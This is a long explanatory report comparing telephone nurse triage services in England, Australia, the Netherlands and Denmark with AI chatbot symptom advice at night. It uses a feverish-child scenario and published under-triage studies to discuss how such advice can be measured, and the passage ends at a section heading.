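# Telephone nurse triage as a precedent for judging AI symptom advice at night

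## What happens when someone seeks symptom advice at night?

Telephone triage is the practice of judging over the phone how soon a person needs care and from which service. The result is called a disposition, such as "ambulance now", "see a doctor within six hours" or "care for yourself at home", and need not include a diagnosis. Several countries run triage lines through the night, when family doctors' surgeries are closed, and England's line, NHS 111, receives more than 50,000 calls a day. People who feel ill at night can now also ask an AI assistant, meaning a general or health-branded chatbot built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Copilot. Neither the assistant nor the telephone line can examine the patient, and both depend on what a worried person manages to describe. Telephone services have worked on how to handle these limits since the 1990s, and researchers have studied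 their mistakes, so they offer a precedent for judging AI advice.

### From NHS Direct to NHS 111

England's first national advice line, NHS Direct, opened in 1998. Nurses assessed callers with the help of software. NHS 111 began in pilot areas in 2010 and had replaced NHS Direct by 2014. The new number was free to call, and the government intended it as the first number to try for any problem that was urgent but not an emergency. The change moved the first assessment from nurses to call handlers, who are trained telephone workers without a clinical qualification. A call handler follows a triage protocol, a fixed set of questions and rules, usually in software, that leads from symptoms to a disposition. A web version, NHS 111 online, followed in 2017, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 online*.

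In most other countries, nurses still make the first assessment. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage*, describe first assessment by non-clinicians as largely British and give Australia's Healthdirect line and the AskMayoClinic line in the United States as examples of the more usual arrangement. Australian governments set up the company behind Healthdirect in 2006, according to its *Strategic Plan 2024*. New Zealand's equivalent, Healthline, is older. Its *When you need more than words* (2025) marks 25 years of service and mentions "midnight fevers".

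NHS 111 received 19.9 million calls in the year to March 2026, or about 54,500 a day, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026). Callers abandoned 613,700 of them. The service issued 17.6 million final dispositions. Of these, 43% directed the caller to primary care, such as a GP practice, 12% led to an ambulance, 7% to a hospital emergency department and 6% to a dentist. Only 9% were for self-care at home. In June 2026 the service received 54,900 calls a day, up from 52,200 a year earlier, according to NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, June 2026* (2026).

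Those counts exclude NHS 111 online, where users completed 792,004 assessments in May 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS Pathways monthly triage data* (2026). The telephone service took roughly 1.75 million calls that month.

The Australian line receives far fewer calls than England's, even allowing for a population a little under half the size. It took 1.4 million calls in the year to June 2025, and 74% of them needed triage by a nurse, according to Healthdirect Australia's *Annual Report 2024-25*. About two-thirds of the calls came after hours.

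### A feverish child at 2 a.m.

Suppose a father is worried at 2 a.m. about his three-year-old, who has a fever, is sleepy and is drinking little. He does not know whether to drive to hospital, ring someone or go back to bed.

The father's description is hard to interpret. Sleepiness in a feverish child can be a red flag, which is a symptom or sign that points to possible serious illness and calls for faster care, but it can also be normal for a three-year-old at two in the morning. Somebody has to ask him whether the child wakes properly when roused, which he may not have tried, and how much he means by "little", because the interpretation depends largely on his answers.

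Advice can be wrong in two ways. Under-triage means directing the child to less urgent care than the condition requires, such as telling the father he can wait for the surgery to open when the child has a serious infection. Over-triage means directing the child to more urgent care than the condition requires, such as sending an ambulance for an ordinary cold. Under-triage can be fatal, while over-triage keeps the family in a waiting room overnight and takes up an ambulance or a doctor that another patient may need.

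Many of the calls where under-triage may have occurred were about small children with a fever. Sexton and colleagues linked 98,946 calls, handled by three urgent care providers in north-west England in 2019 and 2020, to hospital records for the following 24 hours. For 493 patients, a clinician on the phone chose a category less urgent than "within 6 hours", but emergency department staff then rated them as needing immediate or very urgent care. Of these, 180 were children under five, and high temperature was the most common symptom. Sexton and colleagues call this *potential* under-triage, which is sensible because a child can get worse in the hours after a call that the clinician judged correctly.

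### Ringing NHS 111

If the father lives in England and tries the web first, NHS 111 online will not assess his child, because it accepts only people aged five and over. The NHS (2020) tells parents of younger children to ring instead, and NHS 111's *Check your symptoms*, the web service's start page, repeats the instruction below the button that begins the assessment. The NHS's account of how 111 online works says that the web and telephone services use the same algorithm, so the age limit does not come from a wholly separate set of medical rules. The telephone service adds a person who can hear the father hesitate and rephrase a question.

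The NHS guidance gives no reason for the limit, but Neena Modi, a senior British paediatrician quoted by The Sunday Post in 2016, said that recognising serious illness becomes harder "the younger the child". Modi was criticising the telephone service. In Modi's view, nobody had adequately studied whether it was safe for very small children, and even a clinician would struggle to assess them by phone. If that is right, sending the father from the website to the telephone reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it. eConsult, whose online forms let patients send a problem to their GP practice, sets a different limit. It accepts children from six months and says that younger babies should see a clinician.

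The father rings 111. A call handler takes his name, his address and a telephone number so that the service can ring him back (North West Ambulance Service, *What happens when you call 111*). The handler also asks whether the call is about him or someone else. The NHS advises people who ring about another person to be with that person during the call, so that the father can look at the child to answer questions instead of guessing.

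This first assessment is called primary triage. The handler reads questions from NHS Pathways, the protocol software that the service uses throughout England, which puts questions about signs of a life-threatening emergency early. In May 2026, handlers took a median of 5 minutes 16 seconds from the start of triage to the end of the advice, across 111 and 999 calls combined.

If the answers point to an emergency, the handler can arrange an ambulance during the call. The handler can also refer the child to an out-of-hours doctor or an urgent care service, or give the father advice to follow at home. Many calls, though, pass to a clinician. Sexton and colleagues put the share at about 50%, and the official count for 2025/26 is 45% of triaged calls. These clinicians include nurses, doctors, pharmacists and paramedics, according to NHS England's *About NHS 111*.

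Suppose the father's answers lead the protocol to assign him a call-back from a nurse, which he cannot request himself. The call-back is secondary triage, a later telephone assessment of the same patient by a clinician. The nurse may repeat questions he has already answered and may reach a different conclusion. At the providers that Sexton and colleagues studied, the clinicians used a second software package and chose among seven levels of urgency: "emergency", care within one hour, within two hours, within four to six hours, within 24 hours, a routine appointment, and self-care.

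The father now has to wait. Nurses ring the people with the most serious symptoms first, so his place in the queue depends on what he told the call handler. During the wait he relies on safety-netting, which is advice about which changes to watch for, over what time, and how to get help if they occur. For a child under five, the NHS tells parents to ring 111 again if symptoms get worse, and to ring 999 if there are signs of a life-threatening illness. Those instructions are general, and good safety-netting for this child would name the changes that matter, such as becoming hard to wake or refusing all drinks, and say how soon the father should look again.

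Some of the service's rules protect callers who lose contact with it. If the father misses the call, the nurse will try up to three times and then leave a message. After that, the father must start again. He cannot cancel the call-back, even if the child seems better, because a nurse has to check that the child is all right.

When the nurse reaches a disposition, it may include an appointment. About 21% of final dispositions in 2025/26 did, and roughly a million of those appointments were at out-of-hours treatment centres or in patients' homes.

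### Ringing a line where a nurse does the triage

In Australia the father would ring 1800MEDICARE, as the government now promotes the Healthdirect line. The line is free, runs day and night, and does not require a Medicare card, according to the Australian Department of Health's *New 1800MEDICARE offers free, 24/7 health advice anywhere in Australia*. Healthdirect also has non-clinical operators on its helplines, but a registered nurse does the triage. The nurse who first hears that the child is sleepy can therefore ask about it at once, and the father does not have to repeat the story to a second person an hour later.

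The nurse's next step depends on how urgent the problem seems. In an emergency, the nurse transfers the call to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. For problems that are urgent but not life-threatening, the nurse can book some callers into an urgent care clinic and, in several states, connect them by video to a virtual emergency department, according to Healthdirect Australia's *healthdirect (1800MEDICARE)*. Between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., and all weekend, a nurse who recommends seeing a GP may arrange a phone or video consultation (1800MEDICARE, 2026). The service also offers to text the father a summary of the advice, so he doesn't have to rely on his memory of a late-night call.

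More than 750 registered nurses work on the line with the help of an AI-assisted triage tool, according to Healthdirect Australia's *Research shows healthdirect is transforming how Australians access healthcare*. Healthdirect Australia's *Quarterly Report January – March 2026* reports that nurses and the tool agreed 83% of the time. That figure doesn't show who was right in the remaining 17%, but it does show that nurses depart from the software fairly often. Qualified staff, rather than the tool, are responsible for all clinical decisions under Healthdirect Australia's *healthdirect (1800MEDICARE) helpline collection notice*.

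### Asking an AI assistant

The father could instead type into a chatbot that his three-year-old has a fever, is sleepy and isn't drinking much, and ask what to do. He would get a reply within seconds, without a queue or recorded menu, and could ask as many further questions as he liked without feeling that he was wasting a nurse's time.

The first reply depends on what he typed. He mentioned the sleepiness because it frightened him, but he may have left out that the child has hardly passed urine since lunch because he doesn't know it matters. Call handlers have a protocol largely to catch omissions like this. An AI assistant may ask about it or answer straight away.

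The answers also differ in form. NHS 111 ends a call with one disposition, while a chatbot's reply may set out several, each with its own conditions (hospital if the child is difficult to rouse, a doctor in the morning if not). Such a reply contains triage advice and some safety-netting, but the father has to do the last step of the triage himself by deciding which description fits. If he decides that the child needs a doctor, he must usually find one, and no nurse will ring later to ask how the child is.

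Healthdirect Australia warns that a chatbot drawing on its chest pain web page may leave out the page's prompt to ring 000. The organisation has an interest in how others use its material, and it gives no figure for how often the omission happens. Still, the warning identifies a real weakness in reused advice, which can keep the medical facts but lose the instruction to act on them. Healthdirect Australia is also building its own assistant, which is designed to pass people to the helpline where that is clinically appropriate. The trial version works only on synthetic patient records.

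### What the father would otherwise have done

Comparing an AI assistant with a nurse is fair only if the father could have reached a nurse. On some nights and in some countries, he could have spoken to one within minutes. Otherwise, he would have waited for a call-back, searched the web, or put the child back to bed and waited for the surgery to open.

The risks of waiting until morning are easy to overlook because no service records the cases in which nobody sought advice. Healthdirect Australia estimates that about one in five callers to its line are more seriously ill than they had thought. It also reports that, of the callers who had meant to go to an emergency department, nurses directed 61% to less urgent care. Both figures are based on the service's own triage decisions, not on what later happened to the patients, so they cannot prove that the nurses were right. They suggest that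 people without advice both underestimate and overestimate urgency, and that even imperfect advice could improve their judgement.

Web search is also becoming more like a chatbot. Healthdirect Australia finds that most health searches that produce an AI-generated answer now end without a visit to any website. A father who thinks he is only looking something up may therefore be reading an AI reply at the top of the results page, without having chosen to consult an assistant.

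An assistant that judges urgency less well than a nurse might still help a parent who has nobody to ring. That argument is much weaker in England, where NHS 111 is free and open at 2 a.m., and callers in June 2026 waited an average of 81 seconds for an answer.

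## How often does telephone triage underestimate urgency?

We need to know how often nurses underestimate urgency before we can say how much worse an AI assistant is at judging it. Published figures for telephone under-triage range from below 2% to above 50%. Services differ in quality, but much of the spread comes from differences in how researchers count under-triage.

### Measuring a triage decision

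Suppose a service sorts its callers into "urgent" and "not urgent", and someone later establishes who really needed urgent care. Each call then falls into one of four groups:

- true positive (TP): the patient needed urgent care, and triage marked the call as urgent
- false negative (FN): the patient needed urgent care, and triage marked the call as not urgent (under-triage)
- false positive (FP): the patient did not need urgent care, and triage marked the call as urgent (over-triage)
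- true negative (TN): the patient did not need urgent care, and triage marked the call as not urgent

Researchers combine these counts into three measures of accuracy:

- Sensitivity = TP ÷ (TP + FN), the share of patients needing urgent care whom triage marked as urgent
- Specificity = TN ÷ (TN + FP), the share of patients not needing urgent care whom triage marked as not urgent
- Positive predictive value = TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of "urgent" decisions that were right

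An under-triage rate can mean either of two things. One is the share of seriously ill patients whom triage missed, which equals 1 − sensitivity. The other is the number of missed patients divided by all calls. A simple formula connects them:

Under-triaged share of all calls = (1 − sensitivity) × share of callers who needed urgent care

Few people who ring a general advice line are seriously ill, so the share of all calls that are under-triaged is nearly always small. If 3% of callers had emergencies, a service that told every caller to stay at home would miss every emergency but under-triage only 3% of calls.

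The calls from north-west England that Sexton and colleagues linked to hospital records show how much the measures can differ. In the table below, "care within two hours" or sooner counts as an urgent decision, and a visit to an emergency department in the next 24 hours counts as the sign that the patient needed an urgent decision. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts and the number of patients who made such a visit (18,769).

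| | Call handler (primary triage) | Clinician (secondary triage) |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent decisions, out of 98,946 calls | 70,428 | 19,984 |
| Urgent decisions followed by an emergency department visit | 14,616 | 9,188 |
| Positive predictive value | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Sensitivity | about 78% | about 49% |
| Specificity | about 30% | about 87% |

Call handlers classed 71% of these calls as urgent, so they caught most of the patients who later went to hospital, but also many who did not. The clinicians who rang back classed only 20% as urgent. Their urgent decisions were right more than twice as often, but they put about half of the patients who later went to hospital in less urgent categories. Many of those patients could probably have waited, since emergency departments sent about two-thirds of them home.

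A service can usually raise its sensitivity by accepting lower specificity. *Safety and effectiveness of remote pre-hospital triage for appropriate emergency department attendances* (Burns, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024), a review for Ireland's Health Research Board, describes a telephone service for people with suspected Covid-19. After the service added loss of taste and smell to its list of symptoms, its sensitivity for death or organ failure rose to 85.7%, and the share of false positives rose from 38.5% to 48.5%.

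### Who decides what the patient needed?

All of these formulas depend on a reference standard, the judgement or outcome that researchers check a triage decision against. Every standard in use has its own errors.

An expert panel can judge the decision on what the nurse heard at the time, which is the fairest test of the nurse. But reviewers often work after the event, and Huibers, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*, warn of hindsight bias, because a problem that seemed very urgent during the call often looks less urgent afterwards. Panel members can also favour their own profession. Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners*, had 24 Danish physicians rate recorded calls and noticed that GPs were a little generous to GPs, while physicians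 from the other service were generous to their own colleagues. The panel had no nurses who might have favoured nurses in the same way, so the researchers adjusted their comparisons. A panel also can't learn what the nurse never asked and the caller never mentioned. If a father doesn't say that his child has hardly passed urine, the panel may hear that the questioning was poor but can't tell how ill the child was.

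Emergency department staff see patients in person. In England, they assign each patient one of five levels of acuity on arrival, from "immediate resuscitation" to "non-urgent". However, this rating may come many hours after the call, and individuals and departments rate similar patients differently. It also exists only for people who went to hospital.

Hospital admission is easy to count but depends on more than urgency. Doctors may admit a small child overnight just to watch her. Of the 7,931 patients admitted to hospital in the north-west England data, 59% went home within a day. Lake, Georgiou and colleagues (2017), in *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services*, caution against using hospitalisation as a measure of safety, since a nurse who sends a sick caller to hospital has helped that caller.

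Death is the outcome least open to dispute, but few callers die, and some of those who do would have died whatever the triage decision. Counting deaths also leaves out nonfatal harm, such as stroke disabilities that faster treatment might have prevented.

Another problem with judging triage by hospital visits is that the advice influences who goes. Patients told to go to hospital tend to go, and their arrival then counts as evidence that the advice was right, while some patients who needed care stay at home as advised and never enter the hospital's records. This probably makes the clinicians in the table above look more accurate relative to the call handlers than they were, because the clinicians spoke to the patients last.

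### Three rates from the same calls

In counting potential under-triage, Sexton and colleagues included the 493 patients whom emergency department staff rated as very urgent. They also included any patient whom a hospital admitted within 24 hours if the clinician had chosen a category less urgent than "within 6 hours". The study's 253 clinicians handled 98,946 calls, of which 1,725 (1.7%) met one or both conditions.

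The rate is about ten times as high among only those patients who turned out to be seriously ill. Clinicians had under-triaged 493 (16.4%) of the 3,003 patients whom emergency department staff placed in the top two levels of acuity, and 1,477 (18.6%) of the 7,931 inpatients. Sexton and colleagues give the inpatient count as 1,468 in their abstract and discussion, but 1,477 fits their overall total better after allowing for patients who met both conditions. The rate is almost the same with either count.

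Some of these misses were much worse than others. Of the 493 patients, clinicians had placed 156 in the "within 24 hours" category, 135 in the routine appointment category, and 202 in the least urgent category, which covers self-care and advice to contact a different service. Hospitals later admitted about half of the 493.

The result also depends heavily on the time limit used as the cut-off. The next table shows the share of the same 3,003 patients given a less urgent category than each limit.

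| Less urgent than | Call handler | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 47.5% | 76.8% |
| 2 hours | 17.9% | 44.9% |
| 6 hours | 5.3% | 16.4% |

At every cut-off, call handlers missed fewer of the patients who were admitted to hospital than clinicians did. With a six-hour cut-off, their sensitivity for hospital admission was 94.1%, compared with 81.5% for clinicians. But keeping the call handlers' categories would have sent many people to urgent care unnecessarily, so these figures don't show that the nurses made the service more dangerous by ringing back. Sexton and colleagues conclude that primary triage is not specific enough to be used alone. Still, when clinicians lower the urgency of many calls, they will downgrade some patients whom the call handler had placed correctly.

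These figures cover only the calls that a call handler passed to a clinician. They exclude calls that went straight to an ambulance, which would have included many emergencies that the handler caught, and calls that the handler closed with self-care advice, which may have included some that the handler missed. The sensitivity of primary triage across all NHS 111 calls could therefore be higher or lower than 94%.

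Several of the potential misses may have been sound decisions. Some patients may have gone to hospital because the clinician had told them to go if they got worse after the call. Others may have gone for a different problem. Clinicians may also have given more urgent advice than the category they recorded, and many patients in the middle categories would have had an appointment where a doctor could examine them before sending them to hospital. Roughly the last seven of the study's 18 months were during the pandemic, when neither callers nor services were behaving as usual.

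Excluding short admissions hardly changes the share of inpatients whom clinicians under-triaged, so these admissions are not as serious an objection as they seem. Of the 1,477 under-triaged inpatients, 937 left hospital within a day, including 66 whose admissions were planned. Excluding every inpatient who left within a day, whether under-triaged or not, cuts the number of serious misses by almost two-thirds and leaves 540 under-triaged patients out of 3,228, or 16.7%.

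Under-triage also varies widely between clinicians. Sexton and colleagues modelled the odds of under-triage, adjusting for the patient's age, symptoms and other characteristics. With admission as the standard, and the most extreme 5% of clinicians excluded, the highest odds were 16 times the lowest. If a typical clinician under-triaged 1.5% of calls, the range would be roughly 0.4% to 6%. One of the three providers had more than five times the odds of another, although all three used the same software and a similar mix of staff. Calls of under five minutes had 1.66 times the odds of calls lasting 10 to 15 minutes, possibly because clinicians had skipped some of the software's questions. Calls after midnight had similarly raised odds.

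The patient's characteristics mattered much less. A caller's risk of under-triage therefore depends considerably on who rings back, which complicates any comparison that treats nurses as a single standard.

### Comparing 1.7% with 52%

In one test, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, under-triaged 52% of emergencies. This figure can't be compared with the telephone service's 1.7%, which is a share of all calls, most of which were never emergencies. The roughly thirtyfold difference therefore doesn't show how much safer the telephone service is.

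Suppose an AI assistant had handled the same 98,946 calls and missed 52% of the 3,003 patients whom emergency department staff rated as needing immediate or very urgent care.

| | Patients missed | Share of the 3,003 | Share of all 98,946 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 493 | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| Hypothetical assistant | about 1,562 | 52% | 1.6% |

The assistant misses about three times as many patients as the clinicians, whichever denominator is used. Converting only the assistant's figure would lead to the opposite mistake, because 1.6% of calls looks no worse than the published 1.7%, but the published rate also includes patients who met only the admission condition.

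The threefold gap is an illustration, not a finding about any product. The emergencies in an AI test may be easier or harder than those of people who ring NHS 111, and the test may define a miss differently. With a two-hour cut-off, the clinicians' rate would be 45%, and most of the gap would disappear. The share of conversations under-triaged also depends on how many users have emergencies. An assistant that missed 52% of emergencies would under-triage 0.5% of its conversations if one user in a hundred had an emergency, and 5.2% if one in ten did.

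### Real callers and simulated ones

Huibers and colleagues reviewed research on out-of-hours telephone triage up to March 2010 and similarly found that the safety rate depended on which patients were counted. Triage was safe in 97% of 4,934 contacts across ten studies of unselected real patients, but in only 89% of 1,266 contacts across five studies of real patients with very urgent problems. "Safe" here means that the triage did not underestimate urgency or fail to refer the patient, so over-triage counts as safe.

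Another ten studies used simulated patients. A researcher or actor presented a scripted high-risk problem, and the investigators had decided the correct response beforehand. Only 46% of these contacts were safe, with individual studies ranging from 9% to 100%.

Part of the gap between 89% and 46% comes from the choice of cases, since investigators wrote the scripts to test whether staff would recognise danger. The scripted cases were also marked more strictly, because a script normally has one right answer, whereas an expert may accept several decisions as reasonable for a real patient. Huibers and colleagues consider real patients the more valid test overall, though they acknowledge that scripted cases allow more objective measurement than medical records.

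This matters for AI because researchers often test assistants on vignettes, which resemble scripted calls more than the calls a nurse line receives in a night. If telephone staff mishandled 54% of simulated high-risk calls, a 52% miss rate on written emergencies does not look exceptional. But vignettes should be easier, because they usually state the symptoms, while the telephone staff had to draw them out of the caller. A fair comparison would need to give the nurse and the assistant the same cases in the same form.

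The review has weaknesses. The studies date from 1989 to 2009, so they predate NHS 111, and six of the ten simulated-patient studies took place in emergency departments and urgent care settings. Lake and colleagues scored the review 3 out of 11 on a methods checklist. In their discussion, Huibers and colleagues also say that about 10% of contacts with real patients were unsafe, but that is roughly the figure for very urgent patients. Their own figure for unselected patients is 3%.

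Recorded calls avoid some of the problems with scripts and hospital records. Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage*, used recordings from two regional services in Denmark. In one, GPs answered calls without decision software, while in the other, nurses answered and had to use it. Twenty-four trained physicians rated each decision on a seven-point scale from severe under-triage to severe over-triage. In earlier testing, assessors had agreed reasonably well about the ends of the scale but not about fine distinctions, so the researchers counted only the two worst ratings on each side as "clinically relevant" under- or over-triage.

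The physicians judged 44 of 806 randomly chosen calls (5.5%) under-triaged and 54 (6.7%) over-triaged. This under-triage rate is about three times the one Sexton and colleagues found, though both are shares of all calls sampled. Differences between the services may partly explain the gap, but the reference standards would produce one anyway. A panel can fault a risky decision even if the patient was fine the next day. Hospital records would miss that case, but they include patients who became ill after a call that a panel would have approved.

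The Danish team also assessed 405 calls from or about people aged 30 or over with abdominal pain, which can come from indigestion, a heart attack or a tearing aorta. The physicians judged that 32 of these calls (7.9%) were under-triaged, and the rate was higher at night. Compared with GPs, nurses were about half as likely to under-triage a call and nearly four times as likely to over-triage one.

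The random calls had shown the same pattern. Graversen and colleagues reported in 2020 that GPs under-triaged 7.3% of calls and nurses 3.7%, while physicians of various specialties at the nurses' service under-triaged 6.1%. The nurses took longer, averaging 4 minutes 44 seconds per call against just under 3 minutes for the GPs. They could also pass a difficult call to a physician, which the panel could rate as the best decision. The figures therefore don't prove that nurses have better clinical judgement than doctors, but they do count against the assumption that a doctor on the telephone is automatically safer. The exact percentages are uncertain because each call had only one assessor and the later paper had only 76 under-triaged calls across both samples.

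### Deaths in the Wiltshire trial

A randomised trial can, at least in principle, show whether patients would have fared better without telephone triage by nurses, which none of these studies can. *Safety and effectiveness of nurse telephone consultation in out of hours primary care* (Lattimer, George and colleagues, 1998) reports one that ran for a year in a group of 55 GPs who shared out-of-hours duty for 97,000 patients in Wiltshire.

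The researchers matched evenings and weekends in pairs and randomly chose which of each pair would have nurses on duty. When no nurse was on duty, a receptionist took the caller's details and passed them to a GP. Otherwise, the call went to one of two experienced nurses, who had trained for six weeks and used decision software. The nurse could give advice, refer the caller to the GP or contact the ambulance service. To limit risk, calls about babies under one went to a doctor, as did most second calls about the same patient on the same day, and any caller could insist on speaking to a doctor.

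The service received 14,492 calls, 7,308 on ordinary days and 7,184 on nurse days. Nurses dealt with 49.8% of their calls without involving a GP. Across both groups, 125 patients died within seven days of a call, at an average age of 83.

Lattimer and colleagues decided in advance to treat the services as equivalent if deaths on nurse days stayed below 125% of the number on ordinary days, after adjusting for the number of calls. That set a limit of 83 deaths. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for nurse days was 75, so the services met the test for equivalence. The published limits imply about 67 deaths on ordinary days and 58 on nurse days.

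The review by Huibers and colleagues misreports this result as a "significant difference" in mortality, with 0.9% for patients who went through nurse triage and 0.8% for the others. The trial showed equivalence, and the death counts implied by its equivalence limits give a slightly higher rate on the days without nurse triage.

The trial is good evidence that adding nurses did not cause a large rise in deaths, but much weaker evidence about under-triage. If the nurses had under-triaged 1.7% of their calls, about 120 patients over the year would have received advice that was not urgent enough, and most of them might have recovered anyway. The number of deaths would barely have changed. The equivalence test was also fairly lenient, since it allowed up to a quarter more deaths and treated the count on ordinary days as exact.

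Emergency admissions within 24 hours of a call fell on nurse days, from about 440 to 375 as estimated from the published limits. Lattimer and colleagues attribute the fall to better assessment at the start of the call. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether nurses gave only advice to some patients who should have gone to hospital, only that any such mistakes did not lead to excess deaths. Visits to the emergency department rose slightly but stayed within the limit for equivalence.

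The main trial stopped at 11.15 each evening. Thompson, George and colleagues ran a companion trial through the night, *Overnight calls in primary care* (1999), but it covered only 223 calls, too few to compare harms. These two trials, both from the same team, are the only controlled evidence on deaths that Bunn, Byrne and Kendall found in their review of nine controlled studies, *The effects of telephone consultation and triage on healthcare use and patient satisfaction* (2005). Bunn and colleagues note that randomised trials are generally too small to detect rare harms.

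### Is there a known under-triage rate?

There is no single rate at which telephone triage underestimates urgency. In a later review, Burns and colleagues screened 10,687 records for studies of remote triage in adults and kept 14, 11 of them on general advice services. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome and found the studies too different to combine.

In the studies that compared triage with a later face-to-face assessment, under-triage ranged from 1.6% to 13.1%. The lowest figure came from a study in which doctors visited patients at home within six hours and judged that some had needed an ambulance. The highest came from a study that followed callers for a week, in which the rate rose from 8.7% after one day to 10.6% after three days and 13.1% after seven. The triage decisions were the same at each point, so the rise was due to the longer follow-up.

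Rates were even higher for dangerous conditions that doctors later confirmed. In one study, triage missed 26.5% of strokes and transient ischaemic attacks (brief interruptions of blood flow to the brain). In another, it missed 21.5% of heart attacks and related emergencies. These are shares of patients who had the condition, so they are comparable with the 16.4% from north-west England but not with the 1.7%.

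Earlier reviews offer no firmer number. Lake and colleagues examined ten, one of which reported that between 44% and 98% of telephone decisions were appropriate, with a median of 75%. The underlying studies defined "appropriate" differently. Of the 127 papers that Lake and colleagues could identify, 42 appeared in more than one review, so similar conclusions across reviews may be based on the same few studies.

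Burns and colleagues looked for an accepted safety standard and found little except a target from the American College of Surgeons' trauma committee, which accepts under-triage below 5% and over-triage of 25–35%. They recommend using it for general telephone services until something better exists. The target is of little use until someone specifies whether under-triage is measured as a share of all calls or of very urgent patients. The clinicians in north-west England under-triaged 1.7% of calls, well within the 5% limit, but 16.4% of very urgent patients, far above it.

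The better telephone benchmarks for judging an AI assistant on emergencies are the rates of underestimated urgency among patients who proved to be seriously ill. In studies of real patients, these rates are mostly between about one in ten and one in four, though the studies used different cut-offs and follow-up periods. Only one of the general-service studies that Burns and colleagues found had analysed every caller, from those sent an ambulance to those advised to stay at home. Without more studies of that kind, nobody can calculate the sensitivity of a whole telephone service.

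## What do scripted questions do, and what does a clinician add?

The under-triage rates of a telephone service measure the combined performance of people and software. A general AI assistant usually has no script that fixes the order of its questions, and nobody checks its advice before the user reads it. To judge what the assistant loses without a script or a clinician, we need to know what each contributes. England and the Netherlands make a useful comparison because both use scripted software but put different kinds of staff in charge of it.

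### From the first question to a disposition

NHS Pathways, the software behind NHS 111, has three modules, according to NHS Digital's *How it works*. In Module 0, the call handler checks for immediate danger by asking about consciousness, breathing, choking and fits. Callers who name a serious condition themselves, such as a heart attack or a stroke, get a quick route because they are often right. If an answer is serious enough, the software triggers an ambulance and the questions stop.

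If the father tells the handler that his three-year-old is breathing normally and wakes when spoken to, the handler can rule out some life-threatening problems but not all. In Module 1, the handler opens a body map for the patient's age and sex and chooses a pathway for the main or worst symptom. The father has mentioned fever, sleepiness and drinking little. If none of these is clearly the main or worst symptom, the handler should ask a clinician which pathway to follow.

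Each answer then determines the next question. Questions about the most dangerous causes come first, so one worrying answer can end the assessment early with advice to get urgent care. People get self-care advice only after a series of reassuring answers. The NHS tells users of the web version that more questions usually mean a less serious problem.

Module 1 ends when the handler reaches a disposition, the call breaks off or a clinician takes over. Only clinicians can open Module 2, where they check a handler's assessment or continue one that has become too complex. The RCGP's *NHS pathways national clinical governance group* explains that a clinician can also advise the handler without taking the call. According to NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways is a class 1 medical device*, the software does not diagnose, and it assesses only the symptoms present during the call. A disposition reached at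 2 a.m. therefore no longer applies if the child gets worse at 4 a.m.

Most Dutch out-of-hours GP centres have used the Netherlands Triage System (NTS) since 2011. A triage nurse takes the call, with a GP supervising. Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, describe the steps. The nurse first checks airway, breathing, circulation and disability (mainly consciousness), and sends an ambulance if any of them is in immediate danger. Otherwise the nurse chooses one of 56 main complaints and enters the caller's answers to its questions. After about five questions, the software generates one of these levels:

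| Level | Time limit | Usual help |
|---|---|---|
| U0 | Immediately | Ambulance, with resuscitation |
| U1 | 15 minutes | Ambulance |
| U2 | 1 hour | GP visit or appointment at the centre |
| U3 | 3 hours | GP visit or appointment at the centre |
| U4 | 24 hours | Appointment or telephone advice |
| U5 | None | Telephone advice |

The rating starts low and rises as the nurse enters warning signs. *Testscenario's* (Van der Geest and Postuma, 2026) gives examples that software suppliers use to check their versions. In one, a pale 30-year-old man with chest pain is rated U5 until the nurse enters that he is sweating, which raises the rating to U1. Missing information can also raise the rating. A man with persistent vomiting goes from U3 to U2 if he has diabetes of an unknown type. A reported death is rated U3, but any doubt about the death raises the rating to U0.

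The software also fills in some answers itself. In a scenario for patients who arrive in person, the software records that a man with chest pain is over 55 and arrived between midnight and 9 a.m. It rates him U1.

The software's rating depends partly on a human judgement, the nurse's choice of main complaint. In Erkelens and colleagues' study of calls about possible strokes, the software rated 73% of callers U1 or U2 when the nurse had chosen "neurological deficit", but only 19% when the nurse had chosen "dizziness". The two groups had different symptoms, so the choice does not explain the whole gap. But the test scenarios show that it can change the rating for the same patient. Severe pain from an injured limb rates U3, and adding the complaint "arm problems" changes the rating to U2.

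### Why protocols err towards caution

A missed emergency usually does far more harm than an unnecessary urgent appointment. Let *p* be the probability that a caller has an emergency, *H* the harm of missing it and *C* the cost of an unnecessary urgent response. Treating the call as urgent is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

If missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as responding unnecessarily, a protocol should treat callers as urgent when their chance of having an emergency is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. Most callers just above that threshold will turn out not to have needed urgent care, but treating them as urgent will still have been the right decision.

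The cost *C* falls partly on other patients. NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways designing with clinical equity* describes how designers set rules for Covid-19 patients who measured their own blood oxygen at home. A reading of 92% or less led to an emergency ambulance, while 93% or 94% led to more questions. The designers had to consider that sending too many ambulances would take help away from other callers, while sending too few would harm patients with low oxygen.

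A protocol for call handlers needs a wider safety margin than one for nurses, because handlers lack the clinical training to judge that an alarming answer is probably harmless. Establishing that a patient is safe at home also takes more than one answer, whereas a single answer can show that they need an ambulance.

Triage staff do not always ask those questions. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, a national study of Dutch out-of-hours centres, found that staff quickly scanned the problem and skipped many of the required questions. Even when they correctly advised self-care, the decision was little better than an educated guess. The study recommends assigning low urgency only after thorough questioning, and suggests using software to achieve this.

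Professionals may also benefit from a script. In the Danish comparison by Graversen and colleagues, nurses who used decision software were less likely than GPs to perform poorly on four of ten items about identifying and exploring the caller's problem. Training and longer calls could also explain the nurses' better results.

### What Dutch nurses changed

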